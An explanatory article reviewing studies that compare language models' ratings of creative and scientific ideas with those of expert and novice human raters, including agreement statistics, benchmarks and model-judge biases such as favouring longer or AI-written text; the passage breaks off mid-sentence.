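# How language models' ratings of ideas compare with those of experts and novices, and when automated screening can be trusted

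## What does it mean for a model and a person to agree about an idea?

Language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, can judge ideas as well as produce them. Psychologists use them to mark creativity tests, contest organisers to sort entries, and scientists to decide which hypotheses deserve an experiment. A *model judge* is a language model that someone asks to score, rank or accept ideas. Researchers usually test a model judge by giving the same ideas to people and measuring how closely the two sets of judgments match. How good the match looks depends on what the people rate, who they are, and which statistic the researcher picks.

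Ideas have become easy to generate, and choosing among them is now the limiting step. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, which found that as AI eases some stages of research, delays move to later ones. Of the 637 respondents, about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had shifted towards later work such as physical experiments and data collection (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). The respondents came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented. The problem also differs by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to confirm a predicted protein function, someone has to make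 the protein and test it in a living system.

A longer list of hypotheses to test is not necessarily a better one. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that his team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. He expects AI to help choose among them, perhaps by scoring feasibility, novelty and expected value. He thinks the hard part is deciding what to optimise, since an expensive, uncertain hypothesis could be far more valuable than one that is easy to test but adds little. Scientists already ask AI to help judge their ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT and found that, when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate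 it.

### What the raters rate

Most definitions of creativity require an idea to be both new and appropriate to its task. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, apply both criteria to science. They define *novelty* as how far an idea departs from what already exists, and *value* as whether it is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. An idea needs both, since it is arbitrary without value and redundant without novelty.

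An idea's value has several parts, including *usefulness*, which is how much it would achieve if it worked, and *feasibility*, which is how likely it is that someone can carry it out as described. Moving all of a city's traffic underground, for example, would be very useful against congestion but is barely feasible. When researchers ask for a single rating of *overall quality* or creativity, each rater has to decide how much weight to give qualities such as novelty, usefulness and feasibility. Two raters can therefore agree about an idea's novelty and usefulness and still give it different overall scores. A handful of studies suggest that people give novelty more weight than usefulness, according to *Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022).

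The same word can also mean different things in different studies. The instructions in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) define a feasible hypothesis as one whose variables researchers can measure and test, and have a separate criterion, "probability", for how believable the hypothesis sounds. In a business plan contest, "feasible" would mean something else. The choice of rating method can even reverse the result. *How Should We Measure Creativity in Engineering Design?* compares two established rating methods, one from social science and one from engineering, on nearly 1,000 design ideas. The two methods gave similar ratings of quality, but ideas that scored high on novelty with one tended to score low with the other. A model that closely matched one method's novelty scores would therefore tend to disagree with the other's.

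One way to improve agreement between raters is to spell out the criteria. *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* (Dean, Hender and colleagues, 2006) breaks each dimension of idea quality into parts and gives a distinct description for each level of each scale. Raters using these scales agreed closely, even when the raters and the problems changed.

### The Consensual Assessment Technique

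The best-known procedure in creativity research, the *Consensual Assessment Technique*, gives raters no criteria. The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed it from the late 1970s onwards. It defines a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is.

*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out rules for having judges rate the creativity of products such as poems. The judges must know the field, and they work independently, without training in how to rate. They compare the products with one another rather than with the best work in the field, because a schoolchild's poem would rate poorly against great poems. Each judge sees the products in a different random order. When the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity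 ratings merely reflect these qualities. If the judges agree well enough, usually a reliability of 0.70 or more, the researcher averages their ratings to get each product's creativity score.

In practice, researchers apply the rules loosely. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) found panels ranging from two judges, who between them rated 439 engineering designs, to well over a hundred members of the public. If a model's prompt includes a written definition of creativity and the human panel worked without one, some of the disagreement between them may come from that difference in instructions.

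### Who does the rating

Hennessey and her co-authors hold that agreement among appropriate judges is, by definition, evidence that the ratings are valid, so their claim depends on who counts as an appropriate judge. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, argue that agreement alone doesn't show that ratings are valid, since people without expertise might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium. They distinguish three levels of rater. An *expert*, such as an artist whose work hangs in galleries, has training or professional standing in the idea's field. A *quasi-expert*, such as a graduate student in art, has some relevant training. A *novice* has no special training in the field; many are undergraduates or people whom researchers recruit online.

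Their evidence comes from poems and short stories by more than 200 college students. Experts (accomplished poets, fiction writers, critics and teachers) rated the work in their own field, and 106 other students, the novices, rated both. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71 for the stories but only 0.22 for the poems (1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation). The novices' average ratings of the poems had a reliability of 0.94 with all 106 raters, but only 0.58 with randomly chosen groups of ten. The full group of novices therefore had a consistent view of the poems that differed from the experts' view.

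Quasi-experts do better, at least in writing. Kaufman and Baer report that gifted student writers' ratings correlated with experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. But psychologists' ratings of children's collages correlated with artists' at 0.44, although the psychologists presumably understood children well. Cseh and Jeffries describe two experiments in which quasi-experts were adequate substitutes for experts on a writing task but not on an engineering design task, so a result from one field is weak evidence about another.

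Hennessey and colleagues are less strict. They think familiarity is enough for judging simple products such as collages, and they narrow the pool of judges only for specialised fields such as physics or programming. They also allow untrained raters to judge after seeing some examples with experts' scores. In one such experiment, the raters' agreement with the experts was 0.87 for quality of drawing and 0.90 for creativity, though on just 20 drawings.

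The label "expert" in a published comparison therefore needs checking, because it has been applied both to product designers with at least eight years of professional experience and to raters with three years of engineering coursework. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) used it in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* for people recruited online who had at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. These raters' originality scores correlated at only 0.44 to 0.47 with reference scores from a separate group with formal engineering training. Most of the online raters would count as quasi-experts under the definitions above, so a model that matched them would not necessarily have matched specialists.

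### One idea at a time, or two

In *single scoring*, raters judge one idea at a time, on a scale or as pass or fail; technical papers often call this "pointwise". In *pairwise comparison*, they see two ideas and say which is better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* includes prompts for both. For single scoring, the model is instructed to act as an experienced scientist and evaluate a hypothesis against a criterion defined in the prompt. For pairwise comparison, it is shown two hypotheses and must answer with one word, "left" or "right".

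Scoring 100 ideas one at a time takes only 100 judgements and allows a pass mark. However, the rater must use the scale in the same way from the first idea to the last, and in the same way as other raters. Comparing ideas in pairs avoids that difficulty, since even someone who likes everything has to choose. But 100 ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, although researchers can sample from them, and the winner of a pair may still be a bad idea. The Consensual Assessment Technique combines elements of both formats by having judges score each product relative to the rest of the collection.

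### How to measure the match

The table below shows invented scores from 1 to 10 for eight ideas. The second column gives an expert panel's average, and the last two give the scores of imaginary model judges.

| Idea | Experts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| G | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| H | 8 | 10 | 6 |

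Model X ranks the ideas in the same order as the experts but scores each one two points higher than they do. Model Y matches the experts' ratings of the weaker ideas but ranks their favourite, H, third.

**Pearson's correlation**, written *r*, is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The calculation removes each rater's average and spread, so rating every idea generously doesn't lower *r*. Model X gets a perfect 1.00 and Model Y gets 0.93. Spearman's correlation does the same calculation on ranks and gives the same two values here.

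The **intraclass correlation** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between ideas. Its "absolute agreement" version counts a difference in generosity between raters as error. For Model X and the experts, the ideas contribute a variance of 6 and the two-point gap between the raters adds 2, so the result is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. Model Y, whose average equals the experts', gets 0.94. A second version, "consistency", ignores the gap and gives Model X 1.00 again. If a study reports an intraclass correlation without naming the version, readers cannot tell from it whether the model's scores were too high.

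**Kappa.** For pass-or-fail verdicts, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the pass mark is 7. The experts pass G and H. Model X passes E, F, G and H, and Model Y passes F and G. Each model agrees with the experts on six of the eight ideas, or 75 percent. But Model X passes half the ideas and the experts pass a quarter, so chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, and kappa is 0.50. For Model Y, the chance figure is 62.5 percent and kappa is 0.33. The two models also make different mistakes. Model X passes two ideas that the experts rejected, which adds some extra reading. Model Y makes a *false rejection*, which means it discards a good idea, in this case H, the best of the eight.

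**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the same idea as the experts. Eight ideas make 28 pairs. Model X agrees with the experts on all of them, and Model Y agrees on 26, or 93 percent. Both pairs that Model Y gets wrong include idea H.

Model Y scores very well on most of these measures, but a laboratory that followed its ranking and had money for two experiments would run F and G and never test H. Correlation and pairwise accuracy cover the whole list, including ideas that nobody was going to fund, and they count a mistake at the top no more heavily than one at the bottom. Model X ranks the ideas perfectly, but anyone who applied the experts' pass mark to its scores would accept twice as many ideas as the experts did. Raising the pass mark to 9 would fix this, whereas changing the pass mark would not move H to the top of Model Y's list.

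Coefficient alpha (Cronbach's alpha) answers a different question: how dependable is a panel's average? It gives results very close to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between two of them:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Reliability, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, grows with the size of the panel. Ten judges who correlate with one another at only 0.20 reach an alpha of 0.71, just above the customary threshold of 0.70, so a panel can have an acceptable alpha even when individual judges disagree a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha is a different statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

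### The human agreement benchmark

People disagree about ideas, so no one should expect a model to match them perfectly. The natural standard is how well one more person would have matched the same people. This *human agreement benchmark* depends on the number of raters in the panel.

Suppose that any two raters correlate at *p*, and put every rater's scores on a common scale with a variance of 1. A new rater then has a covariance of *p* with each member of a panel of *k* raters, and so also with the panel's mean. The mean itself varies less than any one rater's scores do, because individual quirks partly cancel: its variance is (1 + (k − 1)p)/k. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the correlation to expect between the new rater and the panel's mean:

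benchmark = p × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)p) )

If two raters correlate at *p* = 0.56, then k/(1 + (k − 1)*p*) is 2/1.56, or about 1.28. Its square root is about 1.13, and multiplying that by *p* gives a benchmark of about 0.63. A model that correlates at 0.60 with the mean of the two raters falls slightly short of this benchmark, which is the proper comparison. The model would seem to beat a human if it were compared with 0.56, the correlation between the two raters. The benchmark rises to 0.72 with ten raters and approaches the square root of *p*, about 0.75, as the number of raters grows without limit.

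A model can score above the benchmark of 0.63. A rater who exactly reproduced the consensus of an unlimited panel would correlate with the mean of these two raters at the square root of that mean's reliability, about 0.85. The correlation would fall short of 1 because the two raters' scores contain noise that nobody could predict from the ideas. A model that scores between 0.63 and 0.85 is following the consensus more consistently than a single person would. A score well above 0.85 suggests luck, or that the model has learned the habits of those particular raters.

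All of this assumes that raters are interchangeable, meaning that any two of them, including the new one, would correlate equally well. Poets and novices were not interchangeable in the poetry ratings. The panel had ten expert poets, as Cseh and Jeffries note, and a reliability of 0.83. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this means two individual poets correlated at about 0.33, so an eleventh poet would be expected to correlate with the panel's mean at about 0.52. The average rating of 106 novices correlated with that mean at 0.22. Averaging had removed most of the novices' individual noise, but not the difference between novices as a group and poets. If a researcher had pooled poets and novices as one kind of rater, *p* and the benchmark would have been lower, and a model could have passed without judging poems much as poets do.

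## On creativity tests and short stories, do models rate like experts or like novices?

If experts and novices can differ as much as they did over the students' poems, a model's ratings could match one group's closely and the other's poorly. Creativity tests and short stories are useful for checking this because people with different amounts of training have rated the same work. Creativity tests were also being scored automatically before ChatGPT.

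### The alternate uses task

In the *alternate uses task*, a person has a few minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Each answer is a few words long, but a study can collect thousands, and traditionally at least two people score each one.

Early automated scoring used simple features such as the number of words. Later methods measured *semantic distance*, which is how far the meaning of an answer is from that of the object. A program analyses a large collection of text and gives each word a direction in a space with many dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts have similar directions. The distance between two meanings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their directions. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using a shovel to fling tennis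 balls for a dog. The angle is 68 degrees and its cosine is 0.37, so the distance is 0.63.

The method is based on the theory that creative people connect remote concepts. But an absurd answer is also remote from the object, and semantic distance correlates only loosely with human ratings. Across 12 languages, the correlations ranged from 0.23 for Hebrew to 0.52 for English, as Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) report in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*.

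Researchers then *fine-tuned* language models, which means they trained them further on answers that people had already scored. The first version of one such system, OCSAI, was GPT-3 fine-tuned on 27,217 scored answers. Another, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. Systems like these have reached correlations of about 0.80 with human ratings, but on answers from the same collections as their training data. A general-purpose model can rate answers without this extra training if the researcher describes what counts as creative and asks for a number. In an earlier test that *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) cites, GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at 0.53 with no scored examples in the prompt and 0.66 with a few.

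Saretzki and colleagues gave the models a harder test with data from elsewhere. They pooled eight German studies by five research groups, which together had collected 49,391 answers from 2,320 people about 15 objects. At least two raters, all instructed in scoring, had marked each answer.

| Model judge | Correlation with human ratings | Lowest and highest in a single study | Range to expect in a new study |
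|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUS | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.51 | 0.36 to 0.55 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 0.32 to 0.79 |
| OCSAI 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.79 | 0.48 to 0.84 |

OCSAI probably performed best because it combines a newer model, GPT-4o mini, with fine-tuning on this task. But the set of answers being rated mattered as much as the model. GPT-4's correlation was 0.20 for car tyres in one study and 0.84 for pens in another. Saretzki and colleagues offer several explanations that they did not test. Some objects bring out more creative answers than others, and a wider spread of quality makes any two raters correlate better. Raters also agree more easily when many of the answers are plainly dull. The participants and the instructions to the raters differed too. Translating the answers into English did not consistently help.

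Saretzki and colleagues compared the models with individual people in the five studies that had at least three raters, calculating how closely each rater's scores followed the panel's total. The average was 0.74 for both the people and GPT-4, 0.80 for OCSAI and 0.66 for CLAUS. They conclude that a model could replace one human rater, but not necessarily a whole panel. We can't tell from their data whether GPT-4 scores more like an expert or a novice, and it is hard to define an expert for a task such as thinking of uses for a brick.

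### Longer answers

The German answers all came from people, but Domanti and colleagues mixed 1,265 answers from 81 Italian psychology students with 3,548 from ChatGPT-4o. The answers proposed uses for a shoe and a fork. The human raters were two university students trained intensively to score this task, which makes them quasi-experts. OCSAI's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59 on the psychology students' answers but only 0.28 on the whole set. The human raters gave 94 percent of all answers a 2 out of 5, which left little variation for any model to match.

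The human raters and the automated systems also disagreed about who was more original. The human raters placed ChatGPT's answers, on average, between those of the more creative and less creative halves of the students, while OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o itself all placed ChatGPT's answers first. The gap disappeared when Domanti and colleagues removed the supporting detail and had the systems score only the core idea, although it had looked like self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text by itself or related models. In an answer from another experiment, for example, the core idea is "portable Zen garden" and the supporting detail is the fine sand, tiny pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks.

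In one of the other experiments that Domanti and colleagues review, OCSAI overrated answers that people had written with ChatGPT's help, and adjusting for length reduced this advantage but didn't remove it. In another, OCSAI still scored answers from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 higher than people's when given only the core ideas. Extra detail therefore raises automatic originality scores, but it may not explain the whole difference.

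### ChatGPT as a fifth judge

Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, tested a more recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, on work by professionals in the cultural and creative industries. Each professional had spent 15 minutes on one of three tasks: drawing a picture that included three triangles, three squares and three circles; getting from 27 to 6 with at least two different operations; or writing a story around ten set words, including "cow", "planet" and "forgive".

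Four people had already scored the works from 1 to 10 under the Consensual Assessment Technique, without detailed criteria. Two were master's students writing theses on creativity and innovation management, one was a postdoctoral researcher in experimental economics, and one was a professional artist with experience in theatre, film and television. Addis and colleagues call them experts, but most were quasi-experts at best for judging a drawing or a story. ChatGPT also scored ten works per task without detailed criteria, and repeated this 20 times in separate chats.

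ChatGPT's scores varied little between runs for the stories and drawings, but more for the mathematics, where one solution got an 8 in one run and a 4 in another. Cronbach's alpha across the 20 runs was very high in every task (0.996 for the drawings, 0.977 for the mathematics and 0.999 for the stories), partly because so many runs average out such differences. The table compares ChatGPT with the four human judges. The "expected" column gives the alpha that would result from adding a fifth person who agreed with the judges as well as they agreed with one another, calculated from the judges' alpha with the Spearman–Brown formula. The averages in the last column come from the published scores of the individual works.

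| Task | Alpha, four judges | Alpha with ChatGPT added | Alpha expected with a fifth similar person | Rank correlation, ChatGPT and judges | Average score, judges / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.90 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 5.7 / 6.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 to 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 4.5 / 6.5 |
| Story | 0.63 | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 5.7 / 5.8 |

Adding ChatGPT to the panel raised alpha in every task, as adding a judge usually does. The increase was about what another similar person would have produced, so ChatGPT agreed with the panel about as well as another human judge would. When ChatGPT replaced a judge instead, the change in alpha depended on which judge it replaced. For the stories, alpha went from 0.63 to between 0.49 and 0.76.

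None of this shows that ChatGPT's scores are valid, meaning that they measure creativity. A program that counted the words in each story would also give the same scores on every run, so its alpha would be 1. The four people gave one of the ten stories an average of 7.0, which put it joint second, but ChatGPT gave it a 4 in all 20 runs and ranked it ninth. More runs would presumably have produced the same score.

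A model's agreement with the panel is better evidence of validity than its agreement with itself between runs, but it proves less when the judges disagree with each other. The four judges' agreement on the stories fell short of the customary 0.70. By the benchmark formula, a fifth person like them would have correlated with their average at about 0.43, so ChatGPT's 0.55 is respectable, though very uncertain with only ten stories. Nobody outside the panel judged the story that ChatGPT ranked ninth, so we cannot tell whether ChatGPT or the panel was right about it.

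People scored the mathematics more than a point below the other tasks, and ChatGPT did not. Addis and colleagues see this as a sign that ChatGPT lacks a human bias against technical work, but its higher scores could also mean that it scores generously when people find a solution ordinary.

### What examples change

A model can also match human scores well while judging differently. Laverghetta and colleagues asked their 72 quasi-experts, science and engineering graduates recruited online, to rate students' solutions to design problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments retain information. The graduates scored each solution's originality, explained the score, and then rated three parts of originality: how uncommon the solution was, how remote from everyday ideas, and how clever. Before rating, 37 of them saw three example solutions with scores of 1, 3 and 5.

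The examples barely affected how well the graduates' originality scores matched those of the raters with engineering training, but they changed the graduates' reasoning. Graduates who saw examples tied originality less closely to remoteness, and their explanations contained fewer comparisons with other ideas. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that people without examples have to search their memories for similar solutions, which draws their attention to how unusual an idea is.

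Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini did the same task. Their originality scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.60 to 0.67 without examples and at 0.74 to 0.76 with them. The graduates' scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.47, so on this task the models were closer to the trained raters than people with a relevant degree were. Part of the gap may arise because the graduates' correlation pools ratings from dozens of people who use the scale differently, whereas each model's ratings come from a single rater.

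The examples also made the models' ratings of different qualities much more alike. With examples, some of the correlations between originality and its parts reached 0.99, whereas the graduates' ratings of the different qualities correlated at 0.45 to 0.67. The instructions allowed a common solution to score high for cleverness, so the ratings didn't have to rise and fall together. Scores this closely correlated would have been almost useless for finding clever but familiar ideas.

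### Stories by 60 people and 60 models

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of model judges with trained and untrained people. The researchers asked 60 people and 60 language models to write four stories each. Each story could have at most five sentences and was based on three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The people were adults in the United Kingdom recruited online, and the models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers removed unusable stories, leaving 431.

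Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience rated all 431 stories. They are the "experts" in the published results, though "quasi-experts" is more accurate. Ninety-six novices rated a subset of 273 stories, with five ratings per story, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated the full set. The table gives average scores out of 5, first for stories by people and then for stories by models.

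| Quality | Graduate students (human / AI stories) | Novices (human / AI stories) | Model judges (human / AI stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 / 2.33 | 2.45 / 3.65 | 2.41 / 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 / 2.70 | 2.48 / 3.47 | 2.33 / 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 1.68 | 2.21 / 2.96 | 2.01 / 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 / 2.17 | 2.70 / 3.33 | 2.86 / 4.14 |

The graduate students rated the human stories 1.25 points higher on creativity than the AI stories. The novices rated the AI stories 1.19 points higher. Like the novices, the model judges favored the AI stories, but by a wider margin of 1.85 points.

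To find out why, Ismayilzada and colleagues measured features of each story and ran a regression, which estimates how ratings change with one feature while the others stay constant. *Semantic diversity* is how much a story's meaning differs from that of the other stories on the same three words. *Lexical complexity* is the number of different words in a story, so longer stories tend to score higher. In the table below, a positive number means ratings rose with the feature, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

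| Feature | Graduate students | Novices | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.56* | −0.32* | −0.58* |
| Lexical complexity | 0.03 | 0.37* | 0.42* |
| Novelty of the mix of main words | −0.03 | −0.20* | −0.21* |
| Change in meaning between sentences | 0.09* | −0.08 | −0.08* |
| Share of words and phrases that don't repeat | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that a rich vocabulary makes stories seem more creative than they are to untrained readers and models, while trained readers look for stories that differ from the rest. The AI stories had larger vocabularies and more complicated sentences, but they resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while the most frequent five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice.

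The regression is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it pools the human and AI stories without controlling for who wrote them. The models used more words and strayed less from common themes, so anyone who preferred AI stories for any reason would appear to reward vocabulary and penalize diversity. For example, the models mostly wrote in the third person and the people almost always in the first or second, so a reader who simply liked third-person stories could produce much the same pattern. The groups of judges do differ, but the regression can't establish why.

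### Did the graduate students mark down AI?

The graduate students didn't know who had written each story, but they knew that AI might have, because the researchers asked them to guess. They guessed correctly 94 percent of the time. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (op ‘t Hof, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people generally rated a work as less creative when they heard that an AI had made it. The graduate students could have recognized the AI stories by their style and marked them down for it, or they could have found some stories dull and therefore guessed that an AI had written them. They guessed wrong too rarely for a comparison of misidentified stories to show which happened.

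However, recognising AI text is not enough to make a reader mark it down. The novices guessed correctly 81 percent of the time and described AI writing as wordy, formulaic and lacking in depth, but they still scored the AI stories as more creative. If recognition explains the graduate students' scores, the students must also have held AI authorship against the stories in a way that the novices did not.

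The graduate students also read far more of the stories, all 431 of them, while each novice rated about 14 on average. A reader who has already seen ten stories set in the heart of a bustling city has more reason to find the next one unoriginal than a reader who has seen only a few. Some of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore come from having read more of the stories. To separate the two, researchers would need novices who read the whole collection or graduate students who read only a small part of it.

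### Stories by people only

One way to avoid the problem of authorship is to look at how judges rank stories that people wrote. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human stories from an online writing collection and 100 stories written by five language models. Human raters saw little difference in creativity, giving the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27. The model judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90.

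Within the human stories, the model's creativity scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.23 with people's. This statistic runs from −1 to 1 and compares how two sets of scores order every pair of stories. Leaving ties aside, 0.23 means they agreed on roughly six pairs in ten. So many top marks would lower any measure of agreement, but the correlation was higher for elaboration, at 0.31, and practically zero for surprise. The model's creativity scores also correlated most with its own elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores, while people's creativity scores were strongly linked to novelty, originality and surprise. A model that relies on the amount of detail would produce this pattern. The difference between human and AI authors can't explain it, because people wrote all of these stories.

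People, too, gave longer stories higher creativity ratings in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)* (Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022), even after the researchers allowed for vocabulary and readability. The paper focuses on a measure of how far apart in meaning a story's words are, based on the theory that creative stories connect distant ideas. The researchers calculated it with BERT, an earlier language model that represents each word in its context. A story about posting a letter to a grandmother scores low, while one about a grandmother who writes to aliens to prevent a war scores high.

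They tested the measure on about 200 student stories rated by ten experts (most with advanced degrees in creative writing or English), four groups of quasi-experts and 108 novices. Its correlation with each group's average rating was between 0.45 and 0.50, so an automatic measure does not have to match novices better than experts. Similar correlations are less surprising when the groups largely agree, as experts and novices did on Kaufman and Baer's student stories. The measure may capture part of what everyone likes. Such measures are also not reliable for every set of stories. In the mixed set that Tutone and colleagues used, stories whose sentences were further apart in meaning tended to get slightly lower ratings from people.

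### When the judge resembles the author

Op ‘t Hof and colleagues asked whether judges favour authors like themselves. They selected 16 stories, four each by Chinese students, Dutch students, ChatGPT-3.5 and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot. Half were deliberately uncreative. Another 30 students from each country rated the stories in their study language, and each chatbot rated them in 30 separate sessions. Most of the students were studying psychology, so they count as novices.

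The students rated the human stories as more original than the AI ones but showed no preference on appropriateness. The chatbots rated the AI stories as more appropriate and showed no preference on originality. These novices leaned the opposite way from those who read the five-sentence stories. But the result depends heavily on a few texts. All four groups of judges gave their highest originality scores to the four stories by Chinese students, and the Dutch students rated the stories by other Dutch students as the least original.

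The two chatbots also differed in how well their ratings matched the students'. Kimi's average creativity scores correlated with the Chinese students' at 0.81 and with the Dutch students' at 0.68, close to the 0.74 between the two groups of students, while ChatGPT's didn't correlate with anyone's. The format may have caused this difference rather than the model, since Kimi was given all 16 stories at once and could compare them, while ChatGPT received them one by one. Both chatbots dated from 2024 or earlier, and neither distinguished well between creativity and appropriateness. Their scores for the two qualities correlated at more than 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the Chinese students and −0.86 for the Dutch students.

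### Which group a model resembles

A model can resemble novices more than experts only where the two groups disagree. Judging uses for a brick takes hardly any expertise, and GPT-4 scores them about as consistently as one trained rater. Experts and novices agree well enough on students' stories that a moderate correlation with either group doesn't show which one a model resembles more.

Models resemble novices most clearly when they compare polished AI stories with plainer ones by ordinary people, but not always. Raters in Tutone and colleagues' experiment saw little difference between the two kinds of story, and op ‘t Hof and colleagues' students found the human ones more original, so in both cases the models disagreed with ordinary readers too. The results also depend on the model. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings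 of Persian literary texts closely matched the average human rating for both human and AI writing, while GPT-4o's matched it less well and tended to be higher for the AI texts.

Evidence from established fiction experts is scarce and old. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which experts assessed stories for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Assessments by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had close to zero correlation with the experts' assessments. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.41), but still far more than the models agreed with them. None of those models is current, and ChatGPT 5.2, the most recent model named in these comparisons, was compared with a panel of four that included only one professional artist. In a fairer test, published writers and novices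 would read the same number of stories, matched for length, and would be asked to guess the author only after they had finished scoring.

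## How well do models match specialists on research ideas?

Specialists are easier to find for research ideas than for short stories, because every working scientist is an expert in some field. Several groups have asked researchers to judge proposed hypotheses and projects, and compared their judgments with those of models.

In an early large comparison, language models matched specialists' judgments of research ideas at best slightly better than chance. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. To measure how well the reviewers agreed, Si and his co-authors split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's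 scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half's scores separated them in the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, reached 53.3 percent, and GPT-4o did no better than guessing.

Agreement among the human reviewers was not far above chance either. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two machine learning conferences agreed 66 and 72 percent of the time. Reviewers of a bare idea have to imagine the results that a finished paper would report, and two reviewers can easily imagine different ones.

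### Scientists judging ideas from their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a much larger test. They started with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. Another 26 models, or in some cases the same one, then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each author received five of these, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated how willing they would be to adopt each one.

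Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6 percent) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. They were experts in a strict sense, since each had written a paper on the puzzle that the ideas addressed. Bao and colleagues found no sign that participants differed from the other invited scientists in career length, output, citations or past use of AI.

Three models rated the ideas on the same criteria and scale as the scientists: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the web. No model's scores correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any criterion. The models came closest to the scientists on the probability that an idea was true. The correlations were low partly because the models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale.

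A correlation of 0.35 may not be poor, because the standard was demanding. Each idea had only one human rater, so that person's quirks were not averaged out, and the correlation pools thousands of people who use the scale differently. With one rater per idea, the benchmark formula reduces to the correlation between two individual scientists, which is unknown here because no second scientist rated the same ideas. The best judge would be as good as another scientist if that correlation were also 0.35, but far behind if it were 0.60.

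Bao and colleagues took a substitute benchmark from peer review. Using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, they checked how often one reviewer's preference between two papers pointed the same way as another's, and found 61.0 percent. A standard formula makes this roughly comparable with a correlation. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, the chance that they put a random pair of ideas in the same order is

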